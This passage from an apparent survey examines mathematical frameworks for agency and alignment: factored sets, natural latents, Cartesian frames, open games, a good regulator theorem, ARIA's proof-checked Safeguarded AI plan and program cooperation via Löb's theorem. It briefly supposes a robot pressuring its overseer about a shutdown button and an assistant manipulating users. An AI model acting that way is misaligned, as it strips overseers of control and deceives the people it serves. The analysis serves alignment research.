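The theorem covers only finite sets. Garrabrant conjectures that it extends to spaces with finitely many factors, even if each factor can have infinitely many values, but expects it to fail in general for infinitely many factors. In that case, history becomes hard to define. For example, changing any single toss in an infinite sequence of coin tosses doesn't change whether the coin lands heads only finitely often, so it is unclear which tosses belong in the history of that variable.

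Inferring the order of variables is also difficult. In 2021 Garrabrant didn't know whether any algorithm, fast or slow, could always decide if one variable must come before another. The hidden factored set can be larger than the set of observed outcomes, and he had no upper bound on the size needed. In his three-bit example, he uses a set of twelve elements to explain eight outcomes.

Searching through factorizations quickly becomes infeasible as the number of outcomes grows. A set of 4 outcomes has 4 factorizations, a set of 6 has 61, and a set of 24 has more than $4\times10^{21}$. A network of only 100 on-off units has about $10^{30}$ states.

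The data may also contain no useful independences, which Garrabrant expects when many hidden factors produce few observable outcomes in an unstructured way. He suggests that the distribution may still provide a clue. Five yes-or-no factors have only five adjustable probabilities, while a distribution over ten outcomes has nine, so only some distributions can come from such factors. He doesn't give a method for using this restriction.

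Both papers use small constructed examples. Shah noted in his summary of the theory that, beyond a few examples of causal inference, nobody had yet applied it to learned features or agents, the uses that had motivated it. Garrabrant and colleagues express interest in using it to interpret neural networks but don't develop the idea.

### Agents and apparent loops

An agent acts on a model of what its action will bring about, so the future can appear to influence the past. In AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the host, Daniel Filan, gives the example of playing the board game Go. He considers a move, predicts its result, and plays it, and the predicted result occurs. If his prediction is a simplified version of the actual result, one might draw causal arrows from the result to the prediction, from the prediction to the move, and from the move to the result. Those arrows form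 a loop, which a causal graph can't contain.

Garrabrant thinks such diagrams confuse a variable with a coarser version of it. The coarse version is a function of the detailed one, so its history can't be larger and, in his sense, it can't come later. The coarse result can therefore come before the choice, and the choice before the detailed result, without a loop. For a delivery drone, "the pizza arrives" could come before the choice of route, and exactly where the pizza ends up would come after it.

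Filan objects that predictions can be wrong, and a wrong prediction isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant agrees that a noisy prediction wouldn't quite have this relation to the future. For example, what the drone with the mislabelled map expects is not a coarse version of the result. This is a serious limitation for alignment, because a theory of dangerous agents has to cover agents that predict wrongly.

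The 2021 paper also proposes a definition of observation, which carries over part of Garrabrant's earlier framework, Cartesian frames. An agent can safely assume that an event $E$ holds if its choice is orthogonal to $E$ and, given that $E$ fails, to everything the agent cares about. Suppose you decide what to do if it rains. Your decision doesn't affect the weather, and it makes no difference on a dry day, so you can make it as though rain were certain. An agent observes the weather if its policy splits into decisions like this, one for each kind of weather.

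The definition excludes some cases that look like ordinary observation. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. After tails it asks you for money, and after heads it pays you if you would have paid after tails. What you would do after tails affects your wealth after heads, so by this definition you don't observe the coin, even if you see how it lands.

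No theorem in either paper involves a goal, a utility function or an agent. Garrabrant labels his applications to agency speculative, and the 2024 paper says only that a theory of causes across levels of abstraction may help people understand systems in terms of their goals. The theorems concern which variables are basic and which depend on them. An overseer could need to know this before she looks for a system's goals, but she couldn't learn the goals from it.

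### When one agent's concepts fit another's

The variables an engineer recovers from a network may not correspond to anything she understands, because two agents can make identical predictions using completely different internal concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what conditions would guarantee that one agent's concepts can still be translated into the other's.

Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains them using *latent variables*, which an agent adds to its model but doesn't observe directly. Alice wants to be sure that her latent $\Lambda^A$ is a function of Bob's latent $\Lambda^B$, whichever latent Bob uses. If Alice is a human overseer and Bob is an AI system, she could then work out her own latent from the system's.

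The theorem makes two assumptions about the agents:

- *Agreement:* both assign the same probabilities to every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- *Mediation:* in each agent's model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent, so the latent explains everything that connects them.

Alice's latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it on their own. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. You can measure it from any large portion of the gas, and once you know it, learning the details of one portion gives you no further information about a distant one.

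Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. Both directions have short proofs in the exact case. For the "if" direction, suppose her latent is natural, and fix the value of Bob's. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent. By redundancy, Alice could calculate her latent from either one and get the same answer. Two independent quantities that always agree must be constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

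For the converse, suppose Bob uses $X_1$ as his latent. It satisfies mediation trivially, because nothing about $X_1$ remains uncertain once its value is known. He could also use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, it must be a function of $X_1$ alone and also a function of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

If Bob's latent is natural too, each agent's latent can be worked out from the other's. Otherwise, only Alice's is guaranteed to be recoverable from the other agent's. Suppose two photographs show the same bicycle, which is red or blue, against unrelated backgrounds. The bicycle's colour is a natural latent, and it could be Alice's. Bob's might be the colour together with the leaves in one photograph, which is enough to work out Alice's latent, but the leaves can't be worked out from the colour. Similarly, an AI system could have every concept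 its overseer has and many others that she lacks.

### Approximate concepts and missing ones

Exact natural latents are rare. They require $X_1$ and $X_2$ to share a feature that can be read from either one without error, and to be independent once that feature is known. The noisy line has no exact natural latent, although its two bits are strongly related. The sent bit satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because knowing the received bit still leaves 0.46 of the original 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the sent bit.

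The theorem is therefore useful mainly because it tolerates errors. Measure the failure of mediation by the information $\varepsilon$ that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still share given Bob's latent, and the failures of redundancy by the uncertainty $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ that each observation leaves about Alice's latent. The uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is then

$$H(\Lambda^A\mid\Lambda^B)\ \le\ \varepsilon+\delta_1+\delta_2.$$

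In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then does the same again. If every bias is equally likely at first, the majority side differs between the two batches less than 2 per cent of the time. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Someone who knows the bias can therefore predict that side with at most about 0.06 bits of uncertainty on average. This guarantee has an explicit error bound, unlike those of logical induction.

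The theorem answers part of the question about an overseer's concepts. It proves that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone could find or calculate it. If Bob's latent is a complete recording of $X_1$, the theorem implies only that Alice's concept can be worked out from the recording, which redundancy already ensured.

Many concepts that matter to people may also fail the redundancy condition. For example, a single email might be the only record of whether a customer agreed to a purchase. The converse half of the theorem then implies that an agent could make the same predictions about the observations using a latent that doesn't determine whether the customer agreed.

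Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the two as separated in space or time, which is reasonable for portions of a gas. It is less clear how to divide a conversation or a company's records. Natural latents can therefore identify shared concepts only after someone has chosen the observed variables, the choice factored sets were meant to avoid.

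Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that different minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain concepts that people recognise, and separately trained networks develop similar internal representations. This evidence makes the theory worth pursuing but doesn't test it, because it includes no measurements of mediation or redundancy. To test the theory directly, one would choose two sets of observations, find a latent that nearly satisfies both conditions, and check whether a trained network's internal variables determine that latent as closely as the bound requires.

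### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat, one of the researchers behind factored space models, has developed a related theory of concepts called condensation. *Condensation*, a review by Abram Demski, describes the theory as similar in goals and methods to natural latents, since both aim to explain how an agent should choose its latent variables. The review contrasts condensation with Claude Shannon's information theory, which is about how to encode information when all of it must be encoded.

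In Shannon's problem, more compression is better, but a well-compressed file can be awkward to use. If a drone stores its delivery records as one compressed file, it may have to unpack everything to find a single address. Condensation also saves space, but it sorts the information so that answering a typical question requires only a small part of it. *Condensation and Relevance*, a follow-up to the review, compares this to vapour condensing into separate droplets. The drone might keep one note on addresses, another on battery use and a third on the weather. The weather note would help answer questions about both routes and batteries, so it is worth keeping separately, and "weather" becomes one of the drone's concepts.

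For alignment, the question is again whether a person could recognise an AI system's concepts. Natural latents depend on what several observations have in common, whereas condensation depends on which questions an agent expects to answer. If a person and an AI system expect similar questions, they would plausibly sort their information in similar ways. But a recommender that only has to predict clicks has little need for a separate record of whether its users are happy, even if its data contain enough information to infer this.

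## What has category theory proved about agents?

Category theory is about how parts connect, whereas factored sets, natural latents and condensation are theories of what the parts of a model should be. Researchers have used category theory to study which properties of a whole system follow from properties of its parts.

A *category* is a collection of objects with arrows between them. If one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Every object also has an arrow to itself that leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. For example, the objects could be kinds of data and the arrows programs that turn one kind into another. In a delivery drone, one program $f$ turns camera images into a map and another, $g$, turns the map into a route. Their composite $g\circ f$ turns images into routes.

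A property $F$ is *compositional* if its value for the whole can be calculated from its values for the parts:

$$F(g\circ f)=F(g)\circ F(f).$$

Running time is compositional, since the times of two programs run one after the other add up. Safety often isn't compositional, because two drones that each land safely on their own can collide if they share a landing pad.

### Frames of choices

Before he worked on factored sets, Garrabrant developed a theory that starts from an agent's options. A *Cartesian frame* over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world $a\cdot e$ to each pair $(a, e)$. A small frame can be written as a table. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives the example of someone who decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

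| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | umbrella in rain | umbrella in sun |
| No umbrella | no umbrella in rain | no umbrella in sun |

A property of the world is a set $S$ of worlds. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside it, and can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it:

$$\exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e\in S,\qquad\qquad \exists a\,\forall e:\ a\cdot e\notin S.$$

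If $S$ is both ensurable and preventable, it is *controllable*. "I have an umbrella" is controllable in this frame. "I stay dry" is ensurable, because carrying the umbrella guarantees it, but it isn't preventable, because someone without an umbrella still stays dry when it's sunny. "It rains" is neither ensurable nor preventable.

Garrabrant also defines observation in terms of choices. The agent observes $S$ if, for any two options, it also has an option that matches the first when $S$ holds and the second when it doesn't. The person in the table can't observe the rain. If she looks out of the window first, the table gains two rows, "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it's sunny", and rain becomes observable.

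The main theorem about these definitions is that no property is both controllable and observable, as long as the environment has at least one option. Suppose the agent could observe $S$, and that in some environment one of the agent's options makes $S$ true and another makes it false. The agent would then also have the option "if $S$ is true, do what makes it false, and if $S$ is false, do what makes it true". If it took this option in that environment, $S$ would have to be both true and false.

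Asking whether an agent can base its choice on a fact that its choice determines requires no category theory, and the proof takes only a few lines. The result also implies that if a robot's behaviour can depend in every possible way on whether its overseer presses a shutdown button, then none of the robot's options can affect whether she presses it. This doesn't protect the overseer, because if the robot can pressure her, it simply doesn't "observe" the button under the definition, even if it receives the signal perfectly.

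The definition has other odd results. Garrabrant adds a third column to the umbrella example, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can no longer control anything, because no choice of umbrella prevents the meteor, yet it counts as observing the meteor. A rock has only one option, so it observes everything. Frames describe what something could do once someone has decided to treat it as an agent, but they can't help with that decision.

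### Teams and their members

Category theory enters when frames are compared. A *morphism* from one frame to another lets the first agent act in the second agent's environment. It translates the first agent's options forwards and the second environment's options backwards, and both routes must lead to the same world:

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f.$$

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, describe a driver who can take a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 to her depending on the weather, or a highway worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth 6. There is a morphism from her old frame to her new one, so she is at least as powerful as before. No morphism goes the other way, because nothing in the old frame is worth 6.

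Morphisms can be used to define *subagents*, of which there are two simple kinds. An agent that commits itself to some of its options is a subagent of the agent it was before. A member of a team is a subagent of the team, with the other members as part of its environment. The Decomposition Theorem states that every subagent arises by combining these two relations. For example, suppose a company can close for the day, or it can deliver by van or by drone, in the morning or in the evening. If it commits itself to staying open, its dispatcher picks the vehicle and its manager picks the time. The dispatcher is then a subagent of the original company, because the commitment turned the company into a team and the dispatcher is a member of that team.

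The theorem is useful to anyone working with the abstract definition of a subagent, because it reduces that definition to two familiar relations. But it is a result about a definition, and it probably doesn't answer a question that anyone outside the theory had asked.

Garrabrant and colleagues raise questions that people outside the theory care about, such as whether a group's values match those of its members, and which members it is most important to keep aligned. They can't answer these questions with the theory yet. It has no probabilities, and it has utilities only when someone uses numbers as the worlds, as in the driver's case. They list adding both as future work. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends frames to many agents and adds a probabilistic notion, "manageability", for what one agent can ensure if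 the others behave in particular ways.

Even control doesn't always compose simply, because an agent that can choose between two frames may control something it would control in neither. Garrabrant had claimed in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (2020) that such an agent controls exactly what it would control in one or the other, but Ramana Kumar replied with a counterexample. In a very simple counterexample, one robot can only turn left and another can only turn right. Neither robot controls its direction, but someone who chooses which robot to switch on does control the direction.

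### Games built from pieces

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Half a game has no well-defined equilibria on its own, because the players' payoffs depend on the missing half. *String diagrams for game theory* (2015) therefore defines each piece of a game relative to a *continuation*, a function that gives the eventual payoff for each possible move in that piece.

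*Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) developed this into *open games*. An open game receives information about earlier moves and passes its own moves on. Payoffs travel in the opposite direction, and the payoff an open game returns to earlier ones is its *coutility*. Each open game also has a best-response rule, which lists the best strategies for given earlier moves and a given continuation.

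Suppose a supplier asks a shop for 3 or 6 pounds for an item that the shop can resell for 5. The shop's strategy states which prices it would accept. If it would accept only 3, the supplier's continuation is

$$k(3)=3,\qquad k(6)=0,$$

so the supplier's best response is to ask for 3. At that price the shop gains 2 by buying, so this is an equilibrium. In the only other equilibrium, the shop would refuse both prices and the supplier asks for 6. The supplier gets nothing whichever price it asks, and the shop is right to refuse 6. This equilibrium depends on the shop's threat to refuse 3 as well, which would cost it 2 if the supplier ever asked for 3.

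*Cyber Kittens, or Some First Steps Towards Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) states that the best response of a composite game is the product of the best responses of its pieces, so each piece responds to a situation that the other pieces create. Replacing the shop with one that can resell the item for 7 requires changing only the shop's piece. The new game has an equilibrium in which the supplier asks for 6 and the shop pays.

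Ghani and colleagues prove that open games form a category in which pieces can be joined one after another or placed side by side. They also show that, for a variety of ordinary games, the open version has the same Nash equilibria and the same best responses away from equilibrium. A new notation should preserve these results, but an economist who already knew the equilibria learns nothing new about them. Ghani and colleagues hope the method will be of practical use for economic models that are too large for the standard tools.

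Composition doesn't make equilibria easy to find. In the example, the rule required each firm's best response in every situation the other could create, not just what each firm does in equilibrium. People who want to predict how several AI agents will interact rarely have anything like this information for even one of them. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) notes that later work extended open games to Bayesian games, in which players have private information. The extension makes the models more realistic, but they still need a best-response rule for each player.

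*Categorical cybernetics* generalises the two-way flow of information in open games to any process with a forward pass, a backward pass and adjustable parameters. In a neural network, data pass forwards, corrections pass backwards, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights. In a game, moves pass forwards, payoffs pass backwards, and players adjust their strategies. *Towards Foundations of Categorical Cybernetics* (2021) describes players by *selection functions*, which take a table of payoffs and return the acceptable choices, such as those with the highest payoff. Each process of this kind with a selection function determines an open game, but not every open game determines such a process. The newer description therefore contains more detail, and the paper presents it as an improvement.

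*Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics* (2024) fits several major reinforcement-learning algorithms into the same framework. These algorithms typically improve their estimate of each state's value by using the estimated values of the states that can follow it, and the framework treats this step as a backward pass. Training a network, playing a game and learning from rewards therefore have a common form. But the algorithms were already known, and describing them in a common form doesn't by itself imply anything about what goals a trained agent will pursue. A theorem that carried a guarantee from one field to another would be stronger evidence for the approach, for example by showing that a known result about equilibria limits what a reinforcement learner can do.

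### Interfaces that change

David Spivak, Nelson Niu and David Jaz Myers are among the mathematicians behind a closely related theory of interacting systems. Spivak and Niu describe a system's interface by a *polynomial functor*, which looks like a polynomial from school algebra:

$$p=\sum_{i\in I}y^{D_i}.$$

Each term of the polynomial represents a possible output of the system, and its exponent represents the set of inputs the system accepts while producing that output. A drone that accepts three commands while flying and one while parked has the interface $y^3+y$. The standard model of an agent has a fixed list of observations and actions, so it handles changes in the accepted inputs less naturally. To define a machine with a given interface, you specify its output in each internal state and the state that follows each permitted input.

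Some of the best-known theorems about polynomial functors are about mathematics rather than agents. For example, Danel Ahman and Tarmo Uustalu proved that polynomial functors with a certain extra structure are the same thing as small categories. Mathematicians find this surprising and useful, but the question arises only for people who already know both definitions.

An engineer who connects two machines may want to know in which states the combined machine can come to rest. In 2015, Spivak published a way to count these states. Each machine has a table with a row for each input and a column for each output, and each entry is the number of states that show that output and stay unchanged under that input. If one machine feeds its output into the other, the combined machine's table is the matrix product of the two tables.

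Suppose a switch has two settings, on and off. The input "hold" leaves it alone, and "reset" turns it off. It controls a motor that can be running, idle or jammed. When the switch is on, a running motor keeps running and a jammed one stays jammed. When it is off, an idle motor stays idle and a jammed one stays jammed. With the rows of the first table in the order hold, reset, and the columns of the last in the order moving, still, this gives

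$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

So under "hold" the combined machine has one resting state in which the motor moves and three in which it is still.

This is the clearest case so far of a compositional theorem that answers a question from outside category theory. The theorem gives the number of resting states but doesn't show whether the machine will ever reach one. It doesn't refer to goals, so it applies to motors as well as agents. Using it to check an AI system requires specifying which resting states are bad and knowing how the system's parts work.

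### Reading beliefs into a machine

Virgo, Biehl and others have studied when an observer can consistently describe a machine as having beliefs. Their *interpretation map* $\psi$ assigns each internal state of the machine a probability distribution over some hidden fact. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, updating the old distribution on that input by Bayes's rule gives the new one.

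For example, suppose two turnstiles count the people entering a stadium by its north and south gates. You can interpret the pair of counts as the belief of someone who started with no idea how popular each gate was and has updated correctly since. After three people enter by the north gate and one by the south, this person would give a probability of 2/3 that the next visitor uses the north gate. The turnstiles pass the test perfectly, although few people would call them reasoners. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* extends the idea to machines that also choose actions.

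*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this idea to revisit the claim from cybernetics that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made that claim in the title of a 1970 paper, but their theorem covered only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex. Researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that do their jobs with no apparent model.

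Virgo and colleagues consider an agent with internal states $X$ and an environment with states $Y$. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and sends back a sensor reading, and the reading updates the agent's state. The whole process is deterministic. An observer chooses a *good set* $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$, such as those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a *good regulator* if there is a non-empty set $R$ inside $G$ that the combined system never leaves once it enters.

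Instead of probabilities, the beliefs in this theorem are sets of possibilities. When the agent is in state $x$, the observer attributes to it the belief that the environment is somewhere in

$$\psi(x)=\{y:(x,y)\in R\}.$$

The theorem states that the agent is a good regulator with the set $R$ if and only if these beliefs meet three conditions:

- After each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every state that the old belief and the reading leave possible. The agent may forget things, but it may not rule out a live possibility.
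- In every state, the belief implies that the goal is currently met.
- In at least one state, the belief isn't empty.

For example, suppose a thermostat controls a heater, and the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree when it is off. After each change, the thermostat switches the heater on for the next step if the room is at 19 degrees or below, and off otherwise. Starting at 19 degrees with the heater on, the system alternates between "on at 19" and "off at 20". If the observer takes these two pairs as $R$, the thermostat counts as certain of the exact temperature at every step.

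But the observer could also choose the largest possible $R$ for the range from 19 to 25 degrees. The state "on" then means "between 19 and 24", and "off" means "between 20 and 25". These beliefs also update consistently. The beliefs attributed to the same thermostat in the same room can therefore be certain or vague, depending on the observer's choice. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They regard a model as part of a stance the observer takes towards the machine, as in Dennett's account of beliefs and desires, although the patterns that make the stance possible are real.

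The theorem covers every good regulator, but some of the models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the belief attributed to it never changes, however complicated the door's movements are. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as she finds clues. They explain the apparent counterexamples from artificial life by placing them somewhere between the two. This explanation is reasonable, but people who ask whether a regulator needs a model usually want to know whether it needs a *non-trivial* one, and the theorem provides no measure of how trivial a model is.

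The proof mostly translates one definition into the other. "The system never leaves $R$" becomes "the beliefs update consistently", and "$R$ lies inside $G$" becomes "the agent believes its goal is met". The only category theory in the proof is a diagram of how the two systems connect, and Virgo and colleagues call the proof rather straightforward.

It also gives an overseer less than Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents that pursue many goals. Their algorithm recovers facts about the environment that the overseer may not have known. Here the overseer must already know how the environment behaves to find $R$, and she needs $R$ before she can work out the beliefs.

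The definitions allow an agent to have beliefs about an environment other than the one it is in, which is more promising for alignment. For example, a drone with a mislabelled map could be a good regulator of the imaginary city on its map, and an observer who describes it that way can represent its mistake. In the exact reading of the free energy principle, by contrast, the attributed beliefs are correct by definition. Virgo and colleagues began this work partly to understand that principle without its approximations, but they don't know whether their theorem has a precise connection to it. They also say that it isn't obvious how to extend the theorem to systems with randomness.

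The observer has to decide where the agent's boundary lies, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. Virgo and colleagues suggest that category theory could help remove the observer by studying every possible choice at once. *Mathematical approaches to the study of agents* keeps the observer's "as-if" stance and uses it to compare several theories in a single notation. It concludes that these theories could be combined in one account of agency.

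### Proofs for large systems

Supporters of category theory can reply that they are building tools, which should be judged by what others can make with them. Their best argument is verification. A system with 30 components and 10 settings for each has $10^{30}$ combinations, far too many to test. If the relevant property is compositional, engineers need to check only the 300 settings of the separate components and how the components connect. It seems unlikely that anyone could prove much about a power grid or a fleet of AI agents without some method of this kind.

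Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the most direct practical test of this argument. In its original plan, experts write a mathematical model of some part of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe. An AI system then proposes a way to control that part of the world and provides a proof that the proposal is safe in the model. A much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system. Category theory is meant to help experts combine models written in different mathematical languages, such as equations for the flow of electricity and rules for the switches that direct it. ARIA has also funded Matteo Capucci, who works on categorical cybernetics and is one of the researchers behind the good regulator theorem.

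Sceptics can point out that safety is often not compositional, as the two drones on one landing pad show. Engineers can make it compositional by adding conditions to each component, such as requiring a drone to reserve the pad before landing, but they have to work out the right conditions without help from the mathematics. Computer scientists were also proving properties of programs piece by piece long before anyone applied category theory to agents.

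A proof about a model also applies to the real system only if the model is accurate enough. If the model leaves out the effect of ice on a power line, a plan can be provably safe in the model but dangerous in practice. Combining twenty models correctly doesn't fix an error in one of them. Models of people are likely to be less accurate than models of power lines, so the approach is most plausible for physical systems that engineers already understand well, and least plausible for an assistant that could manipulate its users.

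Compositional methods also need components with known interfaces, which engineers often have for a power grid but not for the inside of a trained neural network. Safeguarded AI's original plan avoids this problem by checking the AI system's proposals instead of its internals. That is sensible, but the programme could then succeed completely without explaining what goals the AI system has.

A convincing success would be an AI-designed controller for real infrastructure, with a proof that independent engineers had checked and a record of working as the proof predicted. The case would be stronger still if the same team had tried and failed to get the proof without the categorical tools. None of the theorems in the four programmes comes close to this, so in 2026 the argument from composition is still mainly about what the mathematics could make possible.

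## Did these frameworks need new mathematics?

People who expect category theory to prove useful later often make the broader claim that agency has been hard to define because the right mathematics doesn't exist yet. On this view, asking for a theory of goals today is like asking for Newton's mechanics before the invention of calculus. Other researchers think the existing tools are good enough and the field lacks a good definition.

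### Tools that came first

In 1902 Henri Lebesgue published a theory of measure, which extends the idea of length to very irregular sets of numbers. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov used measure theory to state the axioms of probability that mathematicians still use. These axioms define a probability as a measure with a total of 1, and they gave mathematicians a uniform way to handle infinitely many outcomes. For example, if someone tosses a fair coin forever, each sequence has probability 0, but the set of sequences in which the share of heads tends to one half has probability 1.

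Formal logic likewise came before the definition of computation. Gottlob Frege published a formal language for proofs in 1879, and in 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given formula is logically valid. To show that no such procedure exists, Alan Turing first had to define "mechanical procedure", which he did in 1936 with an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. His definition made it possible to prove that some problems have no algorithm.

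John Nash's work on games relied on existing topology. L. E. J. Brouwer proved his fixed-point theorem around 1911, and Shizuo Kakutani extended it in 1941. In 1950 Nash applied Kakutani's version to the map from the players' strategies to their best responses. At a fixed point, every player is already playing a best response, so every finite game has an equilibrium if players may choose at random.

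These cases support the claim about missing mathematics less than they seem to. Kolmogorov could hardly have stated his axioms without measure theory. But Turing's machine uses almost no logic, and he took mainly the problem from that field. Nash needed topology to prove that equilibria exist, but not to define them, and Antoine Cournot had already used the same idea of equilibrium for two competing firms in 1838. The tools that Kolmogorov and Nash needed had also existed for decades before anyone put them to these uses. Measure theory was 31 years old when Kolmogorov published his axioms, and Brouwer's theorem was almost 40 years old when Nash published his proof.

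Claude Shannon's information theory (1948) is a clearer case of a missing definition. Suppose a noisy line changes one bit in ten. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority reduces the errors to 2.8 per cent, but it triples the length of the message, and making errors rarer still requires more repetition. Shannon defined the capacity of such a line as

$$1+0.1\log_2 0.1+0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.53$$

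bits of message for each bit sent. He proved that suitable codes can make errors as rare as you like at any rate below this capacity, so about 1.9 sent bits per bit of message are enough. His proof rested largely on the law of large numbers and other probability theory that already existed. What he added was a definition of information and a new way to reason about codes.

### What the frameworks borrowed

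The frameworks for agency mostly resemble Shannon's theory in this respect.

| Framework | Borrowed | Invented |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-model definitions | Causal graphs, influence diagrams, game theory | A test for agents based on how they adapt; criteria for control incentives |
| Active inference | Bayes's rule, variational free energy, mutual information | Expected free energy |
| Logical induction | Dutch books, theory of computation, Brouwer's theorem | Prices that no efficient trader can exploit |
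| Infra-Bayesianism | Sets of probabilities, worst-case planning | Measures with offsets; new regret bounds |
| Finite factored sets | Partitions, products of sets, polynomials | Histories, and a definition of time based on them |
| Category theory of agents | Categories, polynomial functors, Nash equilibrium | Cartesian frames, open games |

These frameworks mostly introduced new definitions, and their proofs use older mathematics. Finite factored sets come closest to a new kind of mathematical object, but Garrabrant's proof of their central theorem relies on nineteenth-century algebra.

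This doesn't refute the claim about missing mathematics. Its proponents could reply that the frameworks have had limited success because their inventors used old tools.

### Cooperation from a theorem of 1955

One of the most surprising results about agents needed hardly any new mathematics. It concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both will defect.

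The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But adding a comment to one program's code makes both defect.

*FairBot* avoids that problem. It cooperates if it finds a proof, in Peano arithmetic (PA), that its opponent will cooperate with it. As long as PA proves only true statements about the programs, FairBot cooperates only with opponents that will cooperate with it, so nobody can exploit it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate itself. Critch reports that he put a version of this case to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and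 that all of them got the outcome wrong at first, as he had.

The answer comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box\varphi$ for the arithmetical sentence stating that $\varphi$ has a proof in PA. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } \mathrm{PA}\vdash(\Box\varphi\to\varphi),\ \text{ then }\ \mathrm{PA}\vdash\varphi.$$

It might seem harmless for PA to prove "if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, then it is true". But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it can also prove the Riemann hypothesis. The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, then $\varphi$":

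1. Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it proves $\Box\psi$. From $\psi$ and $\Box\psi$ it then derives $\varphi$.
2. PA can formalise the reasoning in step 1, so it proves $\Box\psi\to\Box\varphi$.
3. By assumption, PA also proves $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box\psi\to\varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$.
4. So $\psi$ does have a proof, and by step 1 so does $\varphi$.

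In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others used Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. Levine gives the argument in a few lines. Let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If $\varphi$ has a proof, each FairBot will eventually find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. PA can prove this implication, $\Box\varphi\to\varphi$, from the source code. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves $\varphi$, so both programs cooperate.

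### Programs with limited time

The FairBot of 2014 may search forever for a proof, so it isn't a usable program. Critch's version, FairBot$_k$, checks only proofs of at most $k$ symbols and defects if it finds none. To analyse it, he developed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. If $k$ is too small, two copies defect, but above some threshold they cooperate. Critch also extended the result to pairs of different programs, such as one in Python and one in C++, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will.

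In July 2026 the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof while checking an open problem for Levine. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, by Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), gives a proof for one fully specified system, an extension of PA. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step.

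Duclaux and colleagues built on *Foundation*, a Lean library that already contained Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Most of the new work went into proving that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently. Critch had assumed this, with the effort growing in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than the 16th power of the length, up to a constant, which allows a proof ten times as long to take $10^{16}$ times the effort. This bound is enough because the argument uses it only for proofs that are very short compared with $k$.

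The same methods settled the outcome when FairBot$_k$ meets its mirror image, a program that defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues deliberately designed their proof system so that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Because of this symmetry, the two programs must make opposite choices. FairBot$_k$ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates, for every $k$.

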